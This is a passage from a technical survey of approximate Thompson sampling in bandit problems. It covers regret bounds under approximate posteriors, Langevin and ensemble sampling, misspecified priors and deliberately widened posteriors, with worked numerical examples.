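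The bound covers every kind of error, including harmless ones. If Q misplaces probability only among hypotheses that share the same best policy, the learner behaves exactly as it would with the right posterior. In the worst case, however, the extra regret is of the same order as the bound. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, show this with two arms whose mean rewards are 1 and 0. After n observations of the worse arm, the approximation moves a share n<sup>−b</sup> of its posterior probability to a mean of 2 for that arm. Whenever the learner draws this 2, it is likely to pull the worse arm, and its regret over T rounds is at least of order T<sup>1−b</sup>. If the error is constant, b is zero and regret is linear in T. Logarithmic regret requires the error to fall at least as fast as 1/n.

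### Two ways for a small error to cause linear regret

Phan and colleagues first simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2. The prior favored the worse arm, with a mean of 0.9 for that arm, 0.1 for the better one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two distortions of the posterior that did not change its means. One multiplied the covariance by 4.5², making the distribution over-dispersed, and the other multiplied it by 0.3², making it under-dispersed.

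The over-dispersed version has a KL(P, Q) of about 2 and a KL(Q, P) of about 16. The under-dispersed version has a KL(P, Q) of 7.7 and a KL(Q, P) of 1.5.

In the first round, the exact learner tries the better arm with probability 0.13, the over-dispersed learner with probability 0.40, and the under-dispersed learner with probability below 0.0001. Even after many pulls have lowered the worse arm's estimate to 0.5, the under-dispersed learner tries the better arm only about once in 260 rounds, compared with once in five for the exact learner.

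Both distortions led to more regret than exact sampling over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 runs. The over-dispersed learner collected enough data to identify the better arm but kept pulling the other one. The under-dispersed learner mostly pulled the worse arm, and at the end its data were still not enough to tell which arm was better.

These distortions are mild compared with the ones Phan and colleagues constructed, in the theorems that follow, to produce linear regret from a small, constant divergence.

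**Over-exploration, for any α > 0.** Start from the exact posterior. Divide the density by some r > 1 wherever arm 1, the truly better arm, has the higher mean, and move the freed probability to the region where arm 2 is better. The learner now chooses arm 2 with probability at least 1 − 1/r in every round, however much data it has. The divergence KL(P, Q) is at most log r, so a limit of ε on this divergence permits r = e<sup>ε</sup> and a regret per round of at least

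$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)\,\big(1-e^{-\varepsilon}\big),$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true means. With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 between the means, the learner pulls the worse arm at least 9.5 percent of the time and loses at least 95 over 10,000 rounds. Regret is linear even if the approximation is in use for only a tenth of the rounds and the learner chooses perfectly in the others.

**Under-exploration can occur for any α < 1.** Let Q be the posterior restricted to the region where arm 2 is better. The learner then always pulls arm 2 and loses the whole gap in every round. If the posterior probability of that region is z, then KL(Q, P) = log(1/z), which is 0.105 for z = 0.9.

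This lasts only if z does not fall as data arrive. Phan and colleagues ensure that it doesn't by using a prior under which the mean of arm 2 is independent of the difference between the arms. For example, arm 2 might be an existing advertisement, and arm 1 the same advertisement with a change whose effect is unrelated to the existing version's popularity. Showing the existing version a million times gives no information about the effect of the change, so z stays at 0.9 and the error stays small.

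Both constructions also give linear Bayesian regret if the prior gives each arm some chance of being better. For α between 0 and 1, either failure can occur.

Phan and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. The theorems prove that a small constant error in one divergence does not guarantee low regret, but a typical approximation with such an error may still achieve it.

### Why forced exploration helps only when α ≤ 0

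A simple remedy for under-exploration is to pick an arm uniformly at random with probability p<sub>t</sub> in round t, and otherwise sample from Q. The probabilities must shrink to zero so that random pulls become a negligible share of all pulls, but their sum must be infinite so that the learner never stops trying any arm. Setting p<sub>t</sub> = 1/t satisfies both conditions and adds only about ten random pulls in 10,000 rounds.

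Phan and colleagues prove that this makes regret sub-linear for every α ≤ 0 and any constant error, however large. The argument has three steps:

1. The learner pulls every arm infinitely often, so the posterior probability that the truly best arm is best tends to one.
2. As the posterior probability of the other arms tends to zero, any fixed share that Q gives them makes the divergence grow without limit. To keep the divergence bounded, Q must also concentrate on the best arm.
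3. The share of wrong choices therefore tends to zero, and so does the average regret per round.

The proof assumes either normal rewards with known variance and independent normal priors, or a well-behaved one-parameter reward family with a prior density bounded between two positive constants.

Step 2 fails for α > 0. Suppose the posterior P is certain that arm 1 is best, but the approximation Q gives arm 2 a probability of 0.1. KL(P, Q) is only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, because it averages over P, which gives arm 2 no weight. More data would not raise this divergence, so forced exploration cannot correct the error.

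Even for α = 0, the guarantee may take effect very slowly. If KL(Q, P) is at most 1 and the posterior probability that arm 2 is best is one in a million, sampling from Q may still select arm 2 in 9.5 percent of rounds. If that probability is one in a trillion, the share may still be about 4 percent. The theorem establishes only that the average loss eventually vanishes, without giving a rate.

In the two-arm simulation, forced exploration lowered the regret of the under-dispersed learner but did not help the over-dispersed one. Phan and colleagues also ran a problem with 50 correlated arms for 3,000 rounds, using mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models. With p<sub>t</sub> set to 50/t, or about five random pulls per arm, regret fell for both methods.

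A further test traced the regret of variational inference and the ensemble to the data they collected. Their regret fell sharply when exact Thompson sampling collected the data and the approximation was used only to pick actions from the resulting posterior. When the approximation collected the data, switching to exact draws from the resulting posterior hardly helped. The over-dispersed learner, by contrast, collected data as good as that of exact sampling, and its regret came from how it chose actions.

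### Bounding the error in both directions

The two constructions fail in opposite ways, which suggests limiting both kinds of error at once. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) assumes that two divergences, one with α₁ > 1 and one with α₂ < 0, stay below a constant ε in every round. The constant can be any finite number, but P and Q must give positive density to the same hypotheses.

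The choice α₁ = 2, α₂ = −1 and ε = 1 shows why this condition is so much stronger than a limit on KL. If an event has probability P(E) under the posterior, the two limits imply

$$\frac{P(E)^2}{3} \;\le\; Q(E) \;\le\; \sqrt{3\,P(E)}.$$

The lower limit keeps Q from assigning too little probability to a plausible hypothesis, which was the failure in the under-exploration example. The upper limit makes errors shrink as the posterior concentrates. When the posterior probability that arm 2 is best is one in a million, sampling from Q can select arm 2 in at most 0.17 percent of rounds, compared with 9.5 percent if only KL(Q, P) is limited.

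Huang and colleagues proved logarithmic regret under this condition for arms that either succeed or fail, with a uniform prior on each success rate. Their algorithm is a Bayesian form of UCB rather than Thompson sampling. It computes a high quantile of each arm's approximate posterior and pulls the arm whose quantile is largest. The usual quantile in round t is about 1 − 1/t with an exact posterior. The modified algorithm uses about 1 − 1/t² for the values of α above, because an upper tail with posterior probability 1/t may have a probability as low as 1/(3t²) under Q. The leading term of the regret bound is four times as large as with exact inference. Huang and colleagues also showed that Thompson sampling can still have linear regret when only one of the divergences is bounded.

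Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) later analyzed Thompson sampling itself in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features plus noise. With exact draws, linear Thompson sampling has a frequentist regret bound of order d<sup>3/2</sup>√T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Approximate draws have a bound of the same order if both divergences stay bounded. The theorem also requires bounded features and weights, noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and a reference posterior already widened enough for the frequentist proof.

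Sampling error can make the constants in the regret bound much worse. The bound contains the factor 1/κ, where κ is the probability that a draw is optimistic by at least one standard deviation of the reference posterior. For an exact normal posterior, κ is 0.16, so 1/κ is about 6. With α₁ = 2 and ε = 1, the guaranteed κ is 0.16²/3, and 1/κ rises to about 120.

The guarantee is even weaker for narrow approximations. A normal approximation with 0.3 times the correct standard deviations, like the one in the two-arm simulation, meets the condition only for α₁ below about 1.1. The corresponding factor in the bound exceeds 700 million, although a direct calculation for this distribution gives about 2,300. The bound grows with T at the same order as for exact sampling, but it has no practical use.

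In experiments with 10 arms, up to 20 features and up to 1,000 rounds, replacing a full matrix inverse with a diagonal one gave about the same regret as exact sampling and took less time. The two-divergence condition is hard to confirm for a neural network because the divergences involve the unknown exact posterior. Variational inference does not enforce the condition, because it minimises KL(Q, P), for which α = 0, whereas the condition needs one α above 1 and one below 0.

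### Langevin sampling

Markov chain methods offer another way out, because their error can shrink with more computation. Langevin Monte Carlo needs only the gradients that developers already use to train networks. Let w be the model's weights and L(w) the negative logarithm of the prior density times the probability of the data. Each step moves the weights downhill on L and adds random noise:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \eta\,\nabla L(w_j) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_j,$$

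where η is the step size and ξ<sub>j</sub> is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Without the noise, this is gradient descent, which ends at the single most probable setting. With it, the weights keep moving, and for small steps their long-run distribution is close to the posterior. The troublesome denominator in Bayes' rule does not depend on w, so it drops out of the gradient.

A normal posterior with variance s² shows the trade-off in choosing η. The error in the starting point shrinks by a factor of 1 − η/s² at each step, and the long-run variance is

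$$\frac{s^2}{1-\eta/(2s^2)}.$$

With a step size of η = 0.1s², the variance ends up 5 percent too large, and 44 steps remove 99 percent of the starting error. With η = 0.01s², the excess variance falls to 0.5 percent, but removing 99 percent of the starting error takes 459 steps. As data accumulate, s² falls roughly like 1/n, so the step size must fall at the same rate.

Mazumdar and colleagues show how to keep computation per round constant. Their algorithm starts each round's chain from the final sample of the previous round. One more observation changes the posterior only slightly, so a fixed number of steps is enough. Starting from the prior would require a number of steps that grows like log n. The algorithm can also compute the gradient from a random subset of the data whose size does not grow with n. After the last step, it adds normal noise to the sample to ensure enough exploration.

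With this procedure, frequentist regret grows only like log T, the best possible rate for a fixed bandit problem. The proof bounds a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn Q into P. This version heavily penalises long moves, so the bound rules out the kind of stray probability, far from the truth, that caused the failure in the two-arm example with a false mean of 2.

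The assumptions are strong. The log-likelihood must be smooth and strongly concave in the parameters, which gives it a single peak, and the log-prior must be smooth and concave. The reward distributions must satisfy similar conditions, and each arm's mean reward must be a linear function of its parameters. In simulations with normal rewards, Langevin Thompson sampling had about the same regret as exact Thompson sampling. Both had lower regret than UCB when the prior was neutral or helpful, but higher regret when the prior ranked the arms in the wrong order.

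Sampling can take too many steps when there are many parameters. *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives each parameter a velocity as well as a position. The gradient changes the velocity, and momentum carries the sample further in a consistent direction. Under similar concavity assumptions, the sampling effort needed for logarithmic regret falls from order d to order √d, where d is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 parameters, that would be a hundredfold reduction if the constants were equal.

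*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) extends Langevin sampling to reinforcement learning. Its algorithm samples the weights of the action-value function Q<sub>h</sub>(s, a) directly, without modelling the environment. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step. At each step h, it computes targets from the observed rewards and the estimated values of the next states, then runs noisy gradient descent on the squared error. The learner acts greedily on the resulting action values for the whole episode, so all exploration comes from the noise in the weights.

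The regret bound applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It is of order

$$d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithms, where T = KH is the total number of steps. That exceeds the lower bound for any algorithm by a factor of √(dH). For H = 1, it matches the best known bound for linear Thompson sampling.

The basic theorem guarantees this regret only with probability below about 0.88, because the proof establishes only a constant probability that the sampled values are optimistic. A variant that draws several samples and uses the highest value removes this restriction. The number of gradient steps also depends on how unevenly the data cover the features, so it may grow as learning continues.

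Plain Langevin steps are inefficient in deep networks, where the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For deep reinforcement learning, Ishfaq and colleagues therefore combine the noisy updates with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In tests on a long chain and on Atari games that are hard to explore, the method matched or outperformed leading exploration methods. The regret bound does not extend to these networks. Their posteriors can have many separate peaks, and a sampler that takes small steps may stay near one of them for a very long time.

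## Wrong priors and deliberately widened posteriors

Even with an exact sampler, a learner can draw from the wrong posterior because it started from a wrong prior or assumed a wrong likelihood, the rule that links hypotheses to rewards. Some algorithms change the posterior on purpose, usually by widening it, to get a guarantee that sampling from the correct posterior lacks. These departures from the correct posterior affect regret very differently.

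### How much a wrong prior costs

A news site may have time to suggest only ten articles before a new visitor leaves, which is too few to correct a bad prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the damage. Let ε be the total variation distance between the correct prior p and the learner's prior p′, T the number of decisions, and B the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two actions. If R(p) and R(p′) are the expected total rewards of Thompson sampling with each prior, on problems drawn from p, then

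$$|R(p) - R(p')| \le 2T^2B\,\varepsilon.$$

The proof compares a learner that uses p with one that uses p′. Given the same history, their posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, however long the history is. The chance that they act differently in any one round is therefore at most 2ε, and the chance that their histories diverge within T rounds is at most 2Tε. Once they diverge, their total rewards can differ by up to BT.

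With T = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the site loses at most 2 clicks out of a possible 10. With 50 decisions the bound is 50 clicks, which is the most the site could lose anyway. Even a small error gives an ε of 0.01, such as shifting the mean of a normal distribution by a fortieth of its standard deviation.

The upper bound's quadratic dependence on T is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with many more arms than rounds, where one arm gives a reward near 1 and almost all the others give rewards near 0. One extra arm has probability ε of being the best. Otherwise its reward is very small, but the exact amount reveals which arm is good. A learner with the correct prior tries the extra arm with probability about ε per round, and after trying it knows which arm is best. A learner whose prior gives the extra arm no chance of being best never tries it, and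 loses about εT²/2 in expectation, a quarter of the upper bound.

The loss looks smaller when measured against the regret guarantee for exact sampling instead of the reward exact sampling would earn. The two posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average in each round, so by the previous section's additive bound, the guarantee worsens by at most 4Tε for rewards between 0 and 1, or 0.4 clicks for the news site. In the problem with the extra arm, the guarantee was already vacuous because there are more arms than rounds.

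### When every hypothesis is wrong

Over a long horizon, data can usually overcome a wrong prior that gives the truth some probability. They cannot repair a wrong likelihood, because then none of the learner's hypotheses is true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what happens with two actions, two hypotheses and normal rewards. Suppose a firm chooses between a high and a low price, and considers either hypotheses A and B or hypotheses C and D:

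| | Mean revenue at the high price | Mean revenue at the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis C | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hypothesis D | 0.4 | 0.9 |

When the firm's hypotheses are A and B, it eventually settles on one price. The high price is optimal under A and the low price under B, and revenue at either price supports the hypothesis under which that price is optimal. Which price the firm settles on depends on the prior and early luck. If it settles on the low price, it loses 0.1 per round for ever.

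With C and D, the firm never settles on one price. The high price is best under C, but revenue there is closer to D's prediction, while the low price is best under D, but revenue there is closer to C's. Whichever hypothesis gains probability therefore soon loses it. In this example the evidence is equally strong in both directions, so the firm charges each price half the time and loses 0.05 per round on average.

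Regret is linear in both cases, even though every draw from the posterior is exact. When one hypothesis fits better at both prices, the posterior converges to it, and the firm does well if that hypothesis recommends the right price. In RLHF, a wrong model of how raters choose between responses can cause similar problems.

### Why frequentist proofs widen the posterior

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector a of d known features, and its mean reward is a·w for an unknown vector of weights w. With a standard normal prior and normal noise of variance 1, the posterior is normal with mean ŵ and covariance V<sup>−1</sup>, where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of aa<sup>⊤</sup> over past actions. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, draw from a wider distribution instead:

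$$\tilde w \sim N(\hat w,\; v^2V^{-1}), \qquad v^2 = 9d\ln(T/\delta),$$

where δ is a permitted probability of failure. For d = 100, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this multiplies the standard deviations by about 111. Agrawal and Goyal proved a frequentist regret bound of order d<sup>3/2</sup>√T for this algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors. The true weights need not come from the prior, and the noise need not be normal as long as its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

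The widening replaces the posterior-sampling identity, which holds only on average over the prior. On one fixed problem, the sampled value of the best action may be too low round after round, so the frequentist proof needs each draw to have a reasonable chance of being optimistic about that value. The estimate ŵ can understate it by about √d standard deviations, while an exact posterior draw typically moves it by one, so the chance that a draw makes up the difference is about Φ(−√d), or 10<sup>−23</sup> for d = 100. Multiplying the posterior standard deviation by √d raises this chance to Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16.

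Wider draws are also less accurate. The regret in a round is roughly the error in the weights, measured in posterior standard deviations, times the uncertainty about the chosen action. Over T rounds, these uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT). Optimistic methods use weights within about √d standard deviations of the truth, which gives regret of order d√T. A normal draw in d dimensions already lies about √d standard deviations from its centre, and widening increases this distance to about d. The bound is then d · √(dT) = d<sup>3/2</sup>√T, which is ten times the optimistic bound when d = 100. In return, the learner only has to find the best action for one set of weights in each round. Agrawal and Goyal point out that the optimistic methods have to solve an NP-hard problem in each round, even for simple continuous sets of actions.

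*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound showing that widening the posterior can add the extra factor of √d to the loss. The paper describes widening as tempering, which raises the likelihood of the data to a power α below 1. With α = 1/d, each observation counts as only 1/d of an observation, and a normal posterior becomes about √d times wider. In the paper's example, the learner sets each of d features between −1 and 1, and every true weight is either √(d/T) or −√(d/T), so the learner only has to get the signs right. Even after T rounds, the tempered posterior for each weight has a standard deviation of at least about √(d/T), as large as the weight itself. At least about 16 percent of the sampled signs are therefore wrong, and the total loss is of order d<sup>3/2</sup>√T.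 Ensemble methods also use widening. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) scales up the noise in the ensemble's models for the same reason.

### What can happen without widening

Hamidi and Bayati (2020) proved in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* that the unwidened algorithm can have linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d. One of their examples has 3m features and three fixed actions. The true weights are all close to 1, but the learner's prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

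- The null action sets every feature to zero, so it pays nothing on average and reveals nothing.
- The bad action sets the first m features to −1/√m and the rest to zero.
- The best action sets the first m features to −1/√m and the other 2m to +1/√m.

In the first round, the learner takes the bad action with probability 1/4. It then lowers its estimates for the best action as well, because the two share their first m features:

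| Action | True mean reward | Estimate after one pull of the bad action | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | −√m | −√m/2 | 0.71 |
| Best | √m | −√m/2 | 1.58 |

From then on, the learner takes the null action unless a draw gives another action a positive value. With 300 features, this happens about once in 1,300 rounds, and the learner loses 10 per round until it does. With 1,200 features, it happens about once in 8 billion rounds, and the loss is 20 per round. If the learner widened its posterior by a factor of the square root of the number of features, a draw would give the best action a positive value 43 percent of the time in both cases.

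The prior is off by only one standard deviation per weight. But across 300 weights, the total variation distance between the two priors is almost 1, so Simchowitz and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee.

Data that are less noisy than the learner expects can have the same effect. In Hamidi and Bayati's second example, the prior is correct and the rewards contain no noise, but the learner assumes a noise variance of 1. It observes each weight in a pair once, then observes the one that looks larger a second time. This selection slightly biases each pair of estimates, and the biases add up over many pairs. The learner then chooses between a null action and an action whose value it underestimates because of the accumulated bias. It can again pick the null action for exponentially many rounds.

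Both examples contain a trap, an action that loses reward and yields no information. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) excludes traps by assuming a smooth, rounded set of actions, such as a ball. A small change in the sampled weights then changes the action slightly, so even pessimistic draws produce varied and useful data. Under this assumption, the paper proves that Thompson sampling without a widened posterior has frequentist regret of order d√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The result also holds for draws that don't come from a posterior, provided the noise is of suitable size and favours no direction before it is scaled by V<sup>−1/2</sup>.

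Hamidi and Bayati also found that a constant amount of widening is enough when the best action varies in direction and the learner is about equally uncertain in all directions. They tested this with 50 features, 100 random actions per round and a correct prior. Their algorithm widened the posterior by a factor of 5, switching to the full amount only when uncertainty was very uneven. Its regret was much closer to exact sampling's than to the fully widened version's.

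### Feel-Good Thompson sampling

Widening makes high and low values equally more likely, although the proof needs only the high ones. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, shifts probability towards hypotheses that promise a high reward. Let f<sub>u</sub>(x, a) be the mean reward of action a in context x under hypothesis u, and p(u) the prior. After t rounds the algorithm samples from

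$$p_t(u) \propto p(u)\exp\Big(-\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big[\eta\,\big(f_u(x_s,a_s)-r_s\big)^2 - \lambda\min\big(b,\ \max_a f_u(x_s,a)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The first term penalises hypotheses that predicted the observed rewards badly. The second favours hypotheses that predict a high reward for the best available action, whether or not the learner took it. The constant b caps this bonus. With λ = 0 and η matched to the noise, the formula gives the ordinary posterior for normally distributed rewards.

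Zhang motivates the bonus with two arms and N equally likely hypotheses. All of them agree that arm 1 pays 0.5. In truth arm 2 pays 1, but only one hypothesis predicts that, and the others put it at 0.4 or less. Ordinary Thompson sampling tries arm 2 with probability 1/N, and pulling arm 1 never changes the posterior. For N = T = 10,000, its expected regret is at least

$$0.5\,T\,(1-1/N)^T \approx 1{,}840.$$

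With λ = 1/√T = 0.01, the true hypothesis's weight grows by a factor of e<sup>0.005</sup> relative to its rivals in every round, because its best value is 0.5 higher. Even if the learner had never tried arm 2, the true hypothesis would have half the probability after about 1,840 rounds, whereas under the ordinary posterior it would have 1/10,000. Zhang estimates that regret in this example grows only like √T.

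The general proof splits the regret in a round into two parts:

$$\underbrace{f_u(x,a)-f_*(x,a)}_{\text{overstatement for the chosen action}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[\max_{a'} f_u(x,a')-\max_{a'} f_*(x,a')\big]}_{\text{optimism of the draw}},$$

where u is the sampled hypothesis and f<sub>*</sub> the truth. Under a correct prior, the optimism averages zero by the posterior-sampling identity. On a fixed problem it can stay negative, and the bonus prevents that. For linear bandits, Zhang's frequentist bound is of order d√T, apart from logarithms, like that of optimistic methods. The theorem also sets η to 0.25, so for normal noise of variance 1/4 each observation counts as an eighth of one. That is still a form of tempering, but by a constant instead of a factor of d.

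With the bonus, the new distribution has no standard formula, even when the prior and noise are normal, so the learner needs a Markov chain sampler. The bonus can also create several peaks, in which case the strongest guarantees for Langevin sampling do not apply. Zhang ran the method with Langevin updates in a simulation with 100 features, where the best action had a reward of 1 and the others at most 0.2, and it achieved lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling. For reinforcement learning, the bonus applies to the sampled value of the starting state, and Zhang's analysis covers only environments with deterministic transitions.

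### Fixed problems and averages over the prior

A learner can therefore have a good frequentist guarantee while sampling from a distribution far from the exact posterior. In the example with d = 100, Agrawal and Goyal's widening gives a KL(P, Q) of about 420 and a total variation distance of almost 1. Sampling close to the exact posterior is not always enough for low regret either, since regret is high in Zhang's example even with the ordinary, exact posterior. But that failure depends on an uninformative arm and a prior probability of only one in 10,000 for the truth.

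A Bayesian would reply that such problems are rare if the prior is correct. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from Zhang's 10,000, and the learner's likelihood is also correct. With probability 1/10,000, arm 2 is best and the learner loses at most 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, which adds at most 0.5 to the average regret. Otherwise arm 1 is best and the learner pulls arm 2 about once at most, which adds at most another 0.5. The Bayesian regret is therefore at most 1, so exploring arm 2 more often would gain little on average.

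Hamidi and Bayati cite Russo and Van Roy's result that exact Thompson sampling with a correct prior has Bayesian regret of order d√T in linear bandits, without any widening of the posterior. Goo and Hong extend their minimax result for PSRL to linear-mixture environments, whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions with d unknown weights per step. If the rewards are known, exact sampling in these environments has Bayesian regret of order d√(H³K) under any correct prior, ignoring logarithmic factors.

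This defence is weaker for neural networks, because developers usually choose a prior over weights for convenience and nobody can check that real tasks resemble draws from it. In linear models, fully widening the posterior protects against a wrong prior, but it can increase regret by a factor of √d even when the prior is right.

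## Ensemble sampling and the number of models it needs

In ensemble sampling, the learner keeps m models, each fitted to a differently perturbed copy of the same data, and treats them as m draws from the posterior. This requires neither a formula for the posterior nor a Markov chain. Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed the method in *Ensemble Sampling* for models such as neural networks, which a few gradient steps can update after each observation.

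Every extra model adds computation, so ensemble sampling is attractive only if it works with few models. Most of the theory concerns linear bandits, where exact Thompson sampling is easy. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) acknowledge in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that an ensemble has no clear advantage there. The linear case is still useful for testing whether the method is sound.

### The algorithm

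The setting is the previous section's linear bandit with d features, a standard normal prior on the weights w and noise of variance 1. Each model is a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty for moving the weights away from a starting point. Before the first round, the learner draws a separate starting point u<sub>j</sub> from the prior for each model j. In each round it then

1. picks one of the m models at random, with equal probabilities,
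2. takes the action that is best under that model's weights and observes the reward r,
3. draws a separate noise term z<sup>j</sup> for each model and adds it to r, and
4. refits every model to its own version of the rewards.

After t rounds, the weights of model j are the w that minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(r_s + z_s^j - a_s\cdot w\big)^2 + \lVert w - u_j\rVert^2.$$

The models share all actions and observed rewards. They differ only in their starting points and noise terms, which the learner draws once and never changes.

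### Why a perturbed fit resembles a posterior draw

The minimisation has an exact solution. With V again the identity matrix plus the sum of aa<sup>⊤</sup> over past actions,

$$w^j = \hat w + V^{-1}\Big(u_j + \sum_{s=1}^{t} a_s z_s^j\Big),$$

where ŵ is the posterior mean. For a sequence of actions fixed in advance, the vector in brackets is normal with covariance V. Multiplying it by V<sup>−1</sup> gives a covariance of V<sup>−1</sup>VV<sup>−1</sup> = V<sup>−1</sup>, which is the posterior covariance. In that case, the m models are independent, exact draws from the posterior, as Lu and Van Roy prove.

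Both sources of randomness are necessary. After n pulls of a single arm, the posterior variance of its mean is 1/(n + 1), which is the sum of 1/(n + 1)² from the random starting point and n/(n + 1)² from the added noise. After 99 pulls, the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, but without the added noise the models' standard deviation would be only 0.01. Without random starting points, all models would be identical before the first pull.

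### Why reusing the noise causes trouble

In practice, the models choose the actions as they learn, so the actions depend on the noise terms. Suppose one arm has a known reward of 0, and a second arm has an unknown mean with a standard normal prior. A learner with a single model pulls the second arm three times, gets an average reward of 0.8, and then stops pulling it. The posterior for that arm has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.5, so a draw from the exact posterior would be positive 88 percent of the time. But the model's estimate must be negative, because otherwise the learner would have continued, and it stays negative because the learner gets no more data about the arm. Thompson sampling makes a new draw each time, so it would soon try the arm again.

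With m models, the learner abandons the second arm only when all m estimates are negative, which happens before the first pull with probability 2<sup>−m</sup>. Over 10,000 rounds, the resulting expected loss is about 125 with five models and 4 with ten, so about log₂ T models are enough to keep this loss small over T rounds. With d features, the models must cover every direction in which the true weights might lie, and they must keep doing so as the learner collects data from actions it chose using those models.

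### Early attempts to match the posterior

Lu and Van Roy tried to show that an ensemble's regret is close to that of exact Thompson sampling. Let A be the number of actions and ε the permitted extra regret per round, as a fraction of the largest difference in mean reward between two actions. Their theorem required

$$m \ge \frac{4A}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{4AT}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

The proof starts from the exact result for fixed actions. If the models are independent posterior draws, the share of models that favour each action is close to the probability that Thompson sampling would choose it. The proof extends this to actions that the ensemble chooses itself, because only the number of times each action has been taken matters, not their order. After t rounds, there are at most (t + 1)<sup>A</sup> possible sets of counts, far fewer than the A<sup>t</sup> possible sequences.

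Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in the last step of Lu and Van Roy's proof. The proof considers the actions that Thompson sampling would choose given the ensemble's data, and treats their total regret as that of Thompson sampling running alone. But Thompson sampling alone would have collected different data, and this difference mattered a great deal in the experiments by Phan and colleagues. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, had called the proof sound, but Lu and Van Roy have since acknowledged the error.

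Qin and colleagues avoided it by comparing the two choices on the ensemble's own data throughout. They proved that

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le c_1\sqrt{dT\log A} + c_2\,T\sqrt{\frac{A\log(6Tm)}{m}},$$

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the scale of the rewards and noise. The first term is a known bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second is the cost of using m models in place of the posterior, and it grows in proportion to T unless m grows too. To make the terms comparable, m must be about AT/d, apart from logarithms. With 100 actions, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100,000 models, although exact Thompson sampling needs only one draw per round.

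Estimating a probability from m draws gives an error of order 1/√m, and more rounds do not reduce this error. Proving that far fewer models suffice therefore required an argument that does not depend on the ensemble closely matching the posterior.

### Requiring only enough optimistic models

Frequentist proofs have a weaker requirement, which is that in each round some share p of the models must be optimistic. A model is optimistic if the reward it predicts for the action it ranks highest is at least what the best action actually yields. If the models lie within s posterior standard deviations of the true weights, regret is at most of order (s/p)√(dT). For Thompson sampling with a widened posterior, s is about d and p is constant, which gives the familiar d<sup>3/2</sup>√T. The proofs below widen the ensemble in the same way.

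In 2023, Janz and colleagues used this approach to prove the first useful bound for ensembles much smaller than T. Their result requires about d log T models and covers infinite sets of actions. Their version of the algorithm flips a coin in each round to either add or subtract the chosen model's perturbation, so m models give 2m candidates.

The regret bound was d<sup>5/2</sup>√T, a factor of d worse than for Thompson sampling. The proof shows that the squared perturbations in every direction are large enough on average across the models, but an average of 1 across 100 models could come from a single model at 100. The proof therefore guarantees only one optimistic candidate out of 2m, so 1/p is about 2m and the bound gets worse as the ensemble grows. Because m is proportional to d, this adds the extra factor of d. Janz and colleagues noted that proving a constant share of the models are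 optimistic would remove this factor, but they did not know whether this was possible.

*Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling* (Lee and Oh, 2024) proved a regret bound of d<sup>3/2</sup>√T for a fixed, finite set of actions, without the coin flips. The bound does not get worse with more models, but the ensemble needs about A log T of them for A actions. That is reasonable for 20 actions but not for a continuous set such as a ball, because approximating a ball in 20 dimensions takes on the order of 2<sup>19</sup>, or about 500,000, actions.

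Lee and Oh also connected ensembles to perturbed-history exploration, a method that fits a new model every round after redrawing the noise on all past rewards. Over T rounds, this is equivalent to an ensemble of T models, each used once. A smaller ensemble saves computation by reusing noise.

The 2026 proof by Janz and colleagues combines the small ensemble with the better regret bound. About d log T models are enough for regret of order d<sup>3/2</sup>√T, even with infinitely many actions. The argument starts with a single direction in the space of weights. Each round adds an independent normal random number to each model's perturbation in that direction, multiplied by a factor that depends on the action but is the same for all models. The m models' perturbations therefore behave like m independent Brownian motions (random walks in continuous time) observed at the same sequence of times.

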